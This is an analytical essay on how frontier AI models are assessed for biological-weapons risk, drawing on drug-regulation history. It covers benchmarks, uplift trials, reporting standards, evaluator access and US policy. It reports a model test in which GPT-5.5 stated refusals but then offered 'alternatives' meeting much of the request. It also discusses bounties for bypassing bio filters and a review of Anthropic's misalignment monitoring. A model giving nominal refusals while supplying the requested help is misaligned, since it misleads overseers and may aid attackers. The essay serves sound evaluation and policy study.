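Drug reviewers can eventually count the people a drug has harmed, but nobody can assess an AI model by running a trial in which people try to build a biological weapon. Assessors instead test, mostly with harmless proxy tasks, whether a model can do, or help someone do, work that would bring an attack closer. They would most like to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than with a comparator such as an internet search.

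### What the tests measure

The cheapest test is a set of biology questions, which testers also give to human experts. A low score can be reassuring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. A model that scored lower would be unlikely to guide anyone through real laboratory work, which is harder. A high score is more ambiguous, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials and work with them by hand. The leading models now outscore experts on many of these tests, so the tests can rarely rule out the risk that a model could help an attacker.

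In multi-step computer tasks, testers give the model software tools and ask it to complete work such as writing code for a laboratory robot. These tasks show whether the model can carry out a plan, not just describe one, but they don't cover physical work. A model may also fail only because the testers gave it the wrong tools.

Experts can also question a model freely for hours and follow up on anything surprising, which may reveal abilities that nobody thought to write a question about. The results depend on who the experts are and how long they have, so they are hard to repeat or compare between models.

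Other tests measure safeguards. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes a test it built from 542 expert-written prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The 52 models tested refused from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous prompts, and no open-weight model (one that anybody can download) refused even half. In just three months, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, while those by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. SecureBio has not yet added tests of whether safeguards still work when a user tries to get around them.

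Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well they do, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. Anthropic ran such a trial on planning and acquisition for its Claude 4 models, and other researchers have run one with novices in a laboratory. These trials are slow and expensive, and developers may have released a better model before the results are ready. As in drug trials, the results also depend on the comparator, because a model will seem more useful if the control group has poor alternatives.

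### SecureBio's review of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's filters for biological content were off, so the tests could measure the model's underlying ability more closely. SecureBio gave the later version four sets of questions.

| Subject | Score | Share refused | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (322 questions) | 52.0% | None | None |
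| Molecular biology methods | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Work with especially dangerous pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| Rare expert knowledge (96 questions) | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on all four sets of questions, except for one person who answered only two questions in the last set. Many of the experts answered only some of the questions.

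The comparison with other models is less certain, because SecureBio scored the higher-ranked ones only on the questions they answered. A model that refused 35% of the questions and got 70% of the rest right could have scored anywhere from 46% to 81% if it had answered them all.

SecureBio gives the virology score a margin of 0.3 percentage points, which apparently reflects how much the score varied when it ran the same questions at least ten times. If you treat the 322 questions as a sample of everything a virologist might ask, the margin is much wider:

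1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

This does not threaten the main finding that the model knows a great deal of practical virology, but small differences between models mean little.

On one set of three computer tasks, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 and better than the median expert, but it didn't beat the best model on any of them. On another set of nine, it refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions. In one task the model stated a refusal in every run but often went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request, so counting refusals alone would have overestimated how safe it was.

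Three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also questioned the two versions for about 22 hours. The models usually gave general direction and withheld practical detail, but they could refuse less firmly when a request sounded innocent. When one specialist described the aim and samples of a real project, the model proposed experiments that largely matched the project's unpublished follow-up. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the specialist pointed it out.

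SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, so it could not say whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. It tested the model with the filters off, so it also could not say how reliably the released product would refuse. Even with the filters off, the model's own refusals kept SecureBio from fully measuring what the model could do without safeguards.

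SecureBio judged that the refusals probably limited uplift for novices, but that the model's potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". No novices took part, so SecureBio inferred its judgement about them from how the model answered experts.

### The evaluator's own rules

A developer that arranges an outside review could influence the result by paying for the review, editing the report or training its model on the questions. SecureBio's published rules address all three. It accepts money from some developers to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds anything that might help an attacker, and states whether the omissions affect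 its conclusions. It keeps some questions entirely private so that it can compare a model's scores on those and on questions that may have leaked.

These are good rules, and stricter than those for an investigator's brochure, which the sponsor writes. But they leave SecureBio some discretion, because it promises its own report only where it thinks disclosure is appropriate, and they cannot make a developer invite it back. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing obliges a company to act on the findings. Unlike the FDA, which could refuse to approve etoricoxib, an evaluator can only publish its concerns.

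### Who holds what, and why some of it is secret

| | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data, internal test results and the design of the safeguards | The evaluator's private questions |
| Hired evaluator | Temporary use of the model, and its own questions and results | The model's inner workings, its training data and most internal results |
| Government institute | Early use of some models, and details that developers share privately | Time (Britain's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
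| Public | The developer's model report, and whatever the evaluator publishes | Transcripts, most of the questions and the developer's internal results |

When the FDA reviews a drug, it receives records on thousands of patients but relies mostly on tests that the sponsor ran. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of AI models, runs its own tests, which makes it harder for a developer to mislead it about the results, but it sees much less of what the developer already knows.

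The case for secrecy is also stronger than it was with drugs. Publishing every heart attack in the rofecoxib trials could not have helped anyone cause a heart attack, but a full transcript of a biological test might contain a dangerous answer, and an attacker could use a list of subjects on which a model's safeguards fail to decide what to ask. SecureBio found such gaps with BioTIER. It publishes models' overall scores but gives the prompts only to developers and verified researchers. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because a model may have trained on the answers. Developers also have trade secrets to protect.

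None of this justifies hiding how many questions a test had, whether the filters were on, or how long the testers had. Nissen and Wolski raised concerns about the safety of rosiglitazone using only trial summaries. Outsiders could similarly check much of the reasoning behind an AI model's risk assessment without seeing anything dangerous.

### What developers disclose

STREAM is an attempt to specify what those summaries should contain. It lists 28 things a developer should report about a test that asks a model chemical or biological questions, including how the test relates to a real threat, who wrote and graded it, which safeguards were active, how uncertain the score is and how people performed. The developer should also report what result would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them. If a detail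 is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by accurately describing a bad test.

McCaslin and colleagues cite Vioxx as a warning, writing that Merck purposely obscured worrying data for five years. Their description fits the data on deaths in the Alzheimer's trials better than the data on heart attacks in the VIGOR trial, which FDA reviewers had counted correctly by February 2001.

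*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria considered, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have proved its conclusions wrong. For any single test, the Claude report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

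Some of the omissions affected how a reader would understand the results. OpenAI's reported scores suggested no progress between o1 and the newer o3, because both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and scored about the same on the others. However, the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so the virology comparison favors Gemini.

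All three researchers helped write STREAM, but they let the companies comment on their findings. The reports were among the most detailed available. They date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show what developers chose to disclose without a common standard, and newer reports may be better.

### How much an evaluator can examine

Better reporting cannot make up for tests that an evaluator could not run. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

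| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal signals and train the model further | Substantial | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: examine and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the release depends on the results |

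The tests that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.5 needed only black-box access. Deeper access matters because a model may have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. If evaluators can train the model further on chosen examples, it may stop refusing or perform better, so they can estimate its maximum ability more reliably. But evaluators with such access could leak trade secrets or details that would help someone defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled connections, confidentiality agreements and work on the company's premises, as other industries do.

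The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 covered six weekdays. In about a week, an evaluator can run tests it already has but will struggle to design new ones for an unexpected ability. If the evaluation period is longer, however, the developer may change the model before release, and the results would then apply to a different version.

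*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should also examine the company, including its records and how it makes safety decisions. It proposes giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted one to the public. At the highest of its four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which is the problem the FDA alleges with Tavneos. The paper accepts that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

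### A double-blind test

An evaluator that sends its questions to a developer's computers risks revealing them to the developer, but few developers would hand over the model instead. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) describes a way around this problem. Google DeepMind and its partners put the model and the questions into a sealed computing environment. They used cryptographic checks to verify that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

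OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite run on OpenMined's software. The auditing institute AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but only with a public model and public biology questions.

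The method keeps the test secret from the developer. This suits biological tests well, because the questions themselves can be hazardous, and it makes preparing a model for a particular test much harder. However, the pilot used a small model, and the method does not improve the test itself or give evaluators deeper access or more time.

### The American framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The framework is voluntary and does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and that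 officials may classify the tests used to make that decision.

Officials finished the White House's AI framework by the start of August, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). They planned to give the details only to participating companies. Axios' sources said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It leaves out open models, although SecureBio estimates that they are only about four months behind closed ones. Open models also refuse far fewer dangerous requests than the most cautious closed models.

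The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the White House's AI framework. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's account of the letter, lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages identifying the "trusted partners" who could use a model early. The government's grounds include national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework includes any biological tests. Early coverage of the framework was mainly about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

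In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should keep some test details classified but sees no justification for hiding the definitions and criteria. The FDA's practice supports this argument, because the agency keeps much of a sponsor's file confidential but publishes what the file must contain and the grounds for stopping a trial. A developer who knew the exact threshold might adjust a model to fall just below it, which could justify withholding the number but hardly the whole document.

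The government can also act outside the framework. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using its Fable model, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the department's centre for AI standards were informally reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

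### Outside auditors by 31 December

On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which all signed an AI accord in September. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

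It is also unclear how much the auditors will examine biological risk. The White House described controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but that is a different danger from a model helping someone make a weapon. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that the timetable for controls will cover biosecurity. None of the dated commitments specifies what the auditors may see or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

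## How the measurement errors would appear in AI assessments

An auditor with access to everything an AI developer knows would still depend on what the tests measured. Drug reviewers often had accurate numbers from studies that could not show whether the drug was safe. The studies measured the wrong outcome, used a comparator that obscured the effect, relied on animals that could not have the reaction, included too few patients, or left room for biased judging. AI assessments can have all of these flaws, though the resulting errors are not always in the same direction.

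### Answering questions and doing the work

Regulators approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar, but patients took it to avoid heart attacks and other complications. Similarly, AI assessments score how well a model answers biology questions, but the worry is that somebody might succeed in using the model to make a biological weapon.

Two studies of models from mid-2025 show how far apart these can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

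*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory. The group recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human help. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

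The fourfold gain on questions was therefore not matched by a detectable gain in completing the laboratory work. The models could give participants step-by-step instructions but often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a beginner may not notice such errors. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a model's score may be a poor guide to what a person can do with it.

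Unlike the drop in blood sugar with rosiglitazone, which was falsely reassuring, high scores on biology questions seem to have exaggerated the danger from novices. A cautious reviewer might accept an error in that direction, but assessors who get used to discounting high scores could miss the point at which the scores begin to reflect real danger.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessors already discount too much, and that treating hands-on skill as a major barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One success is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many similar people failed, and chemistry is different from virology. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support, though, because 55% of the novices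 with only the internet grew cells to the required standard, a skill people usually learn from a mentor.

A developer that relies on test scores should say which practical ability each test is a proxy for, and whether any study has found that people do better at the practical work when they use higher-scoring models. Without such a study, a reviewer who knows which questions the model can answer still cannot tell what its users can do with it.

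### Five small steps

VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen, so it could not show how rofecoxib compared with taking nothing. AI developers often compare a new model with their previous one, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase from one release to the next can look small each time while the total increase grows.

Suppose 6.6% of novices can complete some laboratory work using only the internet, as in Active Site's trial, and each of five successive models raises the success rate by 20%.

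| | Success rate | Compared with the previous row | Compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 6.6% | | |
| First model | 7.9% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Second model | 9.5% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Third model | 11.4% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Fourth model | 13.7% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Fifth model | 16.4% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

Five successive 20% gains multiply to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times the starting level, yet the developer could truthfully describe each model as a modest advance. Small gains are also much harder to detect. By the sample-size formula used for rosiglitazone, a trial would need about 12,000 people to detect the first 20% gain, but only about 320 to detect the whole increase. A developer that tests each model only against the previous one would probably never find a statistically significant effect.

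Anthropic partly guards against this. In its April 2026 system card (the report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, it measured uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. But in its cards it also compares new models with recent ones. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test, compared with 0.59 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. This comparison shows almost no change, even though both models scored more than twice the human expert average of 0.22.

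A fixed comparator is difficult to maintain, because researchers can't recreate the conditions of 2023. In one exercise described in Anthropic's June 2026 card, teams of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5 to plan a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. They took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The difference is large, but the time without AI was not measured. Hong and colleagues used a control group and blocked its access to AI, including the AI summaries in search engines, but four of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI tools to help with the study.

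Comparisons between models can also mislead if the testers changed something besides the model. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 result included the effect of safety filters that were off when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. SecureBio rightly drew no conclusion about which product was safer.

Naproxen stayed the same, so researchers could study its effect on the heart separately and correct for it, whereas the previous AI model is a comparator that changes with every release. It is still a useful comparator, because withholding a new model may prevent little harm if an equally capable one is already available. But every developer can make that argument about its competitors' latest models, and the total gain over having no AI keeps rising. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the gain over the best model people can already use and the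 gain over a group with no AI.

### What a harmless task leaves out

The macaques given TGN1412 stayed well because their memory T cells lacked the receptor that the drug acted on in people. A harmless proxy task can similarly leave out the part of the work where a model would help most.

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the work and presented it as separate tasks. The trial therefore could not measure whether AI helps people obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. These omissions may matter because, when Anthropic had five teams of three plan a hypothetical attack with Mythos 5, the teams reported the least help with acquisition and production and more with later stages. If the teams were right, a laboratory trial tests one of the stages where models help least.

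However, people are not very good at judging how much AI has helped them. During the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

A proxy can also include an obstacle that the real task lacks. The trial's participants could not ask anyone for advice, study the tasks between sessions or continue after eight weeks, but a determined attacker could do all three. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave novices the key published paper, which removed a search that AI might have helped with, but did not give it to the models. They think this probably reduced the uplift they measured.

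Automated scoring is another way the proxy can differ from real work. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model designs DNA fragments and a grader checks the designs against set criteria, but nobody makes the fragments. Anthropic warns that the scoring may pass designs that would not work and exclude some valid approaches. The company is "increasingly concerned" that the results are not meaningful proxies, and it intends to stop using the test. That is sensible, but it had already reported results from this test for several earlier models.

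A broader omission is the combined use of several AI tools. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the few small studies published by then had mainly tested chatbots, and that none had examined how the risk changes when someone combines a chatbot with specialised biological models and laboratory robots. Separate tests of each tool could all be reassuring even if the combination was dangerous. SecureBio has since begun to test part of this, with tasks that require a model to operate specialised design tools.

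Pannu and colleagues also recommend testing for dangerous capabilities instead of working through a list of known pathogens. A list is easier to apply, but a model could pass every item and still help with something nobody had listed.

The designers of an AI test know most of what it leaves out because they chose the omissions, whereas in 2006 nobody knew what the monkey tests were missing. The designers can give a reviewer a list of the stages of the real work that shows which ones the test includes and whether each omission probably makes the model look more or less helpful. AI assessors are worse off in one way, because they cannot run an equivalent of the first human trial, which showed within two hours that the monkey tests had failed.

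### What 153 people could not show

GSK's individual trials of rosiglitazone were too small to show a moderate increase in heart attacks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its trial as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI and biology, but it was also too small to show a moderate effect.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the success rate by three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of about 2.1. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie within the confidence interval, so the trial could not rule out effects of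 either size.

The work was much harder than expected, and only nine people finished it. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% power would take about 630 people, four times as many as took part.

The trial did make very large effects unlikely, at least for those models, tasks and participants. This is useful because many people had expected larger effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well outside this trial's interval. The forecasters also did not expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift.

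There were signs of a smaller benefit. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one result below 0.05 is weak evidence. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones.

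After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that, under the model, has a 95% probability of containing the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 86% probability that AI helped at all. They had not planned this analysis, which makes it weaker evidence, but it fits the other results. AI from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, but the size of the effect is not known precisely.

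Developers' own trials can be far smaller. In June 2026 Anthropic described a trial of seven chemists who used Mythos 5 and three who used only the internet. Suppose graders had marked each chemist's plan as a success or a failure. If all seven succeeded with the model and only one of the three succeeded without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. In the crop exercise, two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists were slightly ahead. With so few teams, neither result is strong evidence for or against a moderate difference between the groups.

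Pooling results could reveal an effect that individual trials are too small to establish. Suppose four developers each ran a trial as large as Active Site's, and in each trial 10 of 76 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it. Each developer would find that people with AI succeeded twice as often, but with a confidence interval for that ratio from about 0.7 to 5.6, so each could truthfully report no significant uplift. Together they would have 40 successes among 304 people with AI and 20 among 304 without it. The ratio would still be 2, but the interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.3, which would be good evidence of a real effect.

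GSK could pool trials of rosiglitazone because it held the results of dozens of its own. AI trials would be divided among competitors, who would have to agree on the tasks, the definition of success and the comparator before they started. As with rosiglitazone, researchers would also need to compare people within each trial before combining the results. Unlike a drug, AI models change, so a pooled result for models from 2025 and 2026 might not describe either year's models well.

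A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, suggests running large trials about twice a year, possibly funded by several AI companies. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so offering participants another company's model would add little to the cost. Such a trial would measure the combined help people can get from AI, which is what matters for the total danger, but would not show which model was responsible. The researcher accepts that results would often arrive after a model's release. That might be tolerable for a closed model, because its developer can strengthen the safeguards later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

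When a drug trial records too few heart attacks to compare treatments, researchers usually need more patients. AI researchers who see too few successes can also give participants more time, or measure partial progress as well as completion. Partial progress is easier to measure, but it is a stand-in for success, much as blood sugar was for patients' health in the rosiglitazone trials. When a developer reports no significant uplift, a reviewer should ask for the largest uplift the trial could not rule out and the success rate the researchers assumed when they chose the trial's size.

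### Who judges, and which version

In RECORD, doctors knew which patients were taking rosiglitazone when they decided what to report. In VIGOR, the investigators stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped counting stomach events. AI assessments can have both problems, since graders may know who used a model and developers may test an early version of it.

Hong and colleagues graded the results carefully. Two couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed those from the two groups, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used AI. Many of the results came from laboratory instruments. The researchers lowered the standard for the virus task after the trial had ended, to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials provided. But they did so before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either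 group.

Written plans and conversations are harder to grade. In Anthropic's September assessment, experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. An average would hide their disagreement about whether the model was any use. The chemists may have applied different standards, or the third may have asked different questions or been less skilled at using the model. A reviewer would need the transcripts to find out why the ratings differed.

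Graders may also have a stake in the work. In June, the experts who had guided Mythos 5 in producing attack scenarios also graded how feasible those scenarios were, although Anthropic used independent graders for other exercises. Even a fixed scoring scheme can distort the result. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the scheme rewarded. It reasonably concluded that the model had not become less capable, but a reader who saw only the scores might have thought it had.

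Scoring rules can also change between reports. In the June card, a model reached the level of high concern on the DNA design test if it evaded every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. The September card required a model to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, which is much harder. The change may only correct the wording, but a reviewer should ask how both models would have scored under both rules, when the developer made the change, and whether the developer had already seen the results.

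The version problem arises because tests with human participants take weeks, and the developer is still training the model during that time. In April, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos Preview for these tests and compared it with the released model on automated tests. In June, it had not directly compared the two versions of Mythos 5, but expected them to be broadly similar. In September, Anthropic's summary stated that all the biological and chemical evaluations had used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but a later passage in the same document states that human participants generally used an earlier one.

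The difference between the tested and released versions could affect the conclusion. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts partly because it produced few original ideas and poor estimates of how well its plans would work. But Anthropic acknowledged that these weaknesses might be more pronounced in the version used for expert testing. If so, those tests understated the released model's capabilities. Anthropic did run its automated tests of expert-level work on the final version, which reduces the concern.

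Slow trials have a similar problem. METR counted four new leading models released during the laboratory trial. Participants got access to one of them, GPT-5, only about two weeks before the trial ended.

If developers test an early version of a model, recounting the results cannot correct for differences between it and the final version. The missing heart attacks in VIGOR were easy to add once someone had found them, because the drug had not changed. An early version can still be the better one to test, because developers often remove its refusals. Developers should therefore identify the version used in each test, run the same automated tests on both versions and repeat a small part of the human testing on the final one.

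The reporting standard STREAM already calls for the exact model version and the level of agreement between human graders. But its first version covers only automated tests and question sets, so Reed and colleagues left human trials and expert questioning out of their comparison. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance on human trials. Developers now rely more heavily on small trials and expert ratings, which the standard does not yet cover.

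## How the decision errors would appear in AI assessments

FDA reviewers had counted the heart attacks in VIGOR correctly by February 2001, but the agency took another 14 months to change rofecoxib's label. Accurate measurements don't help if people make bad decisions with them. The same kinds of bad decision are possible in AI assessments, and some have already happened. Most of the known examples come from Anthropic, which has published more about the failures of its own safeguards than its rivals. Several involve cyberattacks or misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) rather than biology.

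### Passing every test on the list

The protocol for BIA 10-2474 broke no rules, but it did not protect the volunteers well. An AI model could similarly pass every biological test on a developer's list and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

Fixed sets of questions are especially prone to this. According to the research group Epoch AI, they made up about 40% of the biological risk tests in Anthropic's model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. They are useful because, as Epoch AI also notes, no other kind of test allows easy numerical comparisons between companies and over time.

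Tests of safeguards can be just as narrow. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new way around its biological filters. The hackers try to get useful answers to eight set questions. If a hundred hackers a month fail, that is strong evidence that the filters block useful answers to those questions, but weaker evidence that they would do so for other questions an attacker might ask. Anthropic acknowledged that it was assuming attackers would want roughly what its filters are meant to block.

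Developers can also change the thresholds they use to assess their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concluded that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give the relevant attackers significant uplift, which means they might have met the old one.

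One argument for the change is that "significantly help" is vague and a more specific threshold is easier to test. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the new wording describes the main danger but worries about ignoring other routes to a new weapon. He also expects developers to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

An AI developer often writes the threshold, runs the tests and rates the result itself, so meeting the threshold is weaker evidence of safety than a drug company's compliance with a regulator's rules. Open-ended testing is easier with AI than with drugs, since no volunteer is at risk if an expert spends another week looking for something unexpected. Reviewers could reserve part of the testing time for experts who choose their own questions. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria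 and change the scope as problems emerge. A developer that rewords a threshold or changes a scoring rule should publish results under both versions.

### Accepting the developer's explanation

Merck's theory that naproxen protected the heart helped delay a warning about rofecoxib, although no placebo-controlled trial supported the theory. A reviewer of an AI biosecurity assessment can make the same mistake by checking only that the developer's rating follows from the evidence the developer chose to present.

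In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but made no redactions.

METR's best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

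How long a low risk rating holds depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, a more capable successor may not be. In biology, a developer could credit its filters for an absence of misuse when no competent attacker had yet tried to get past them, and the low rating might not hold once one did.

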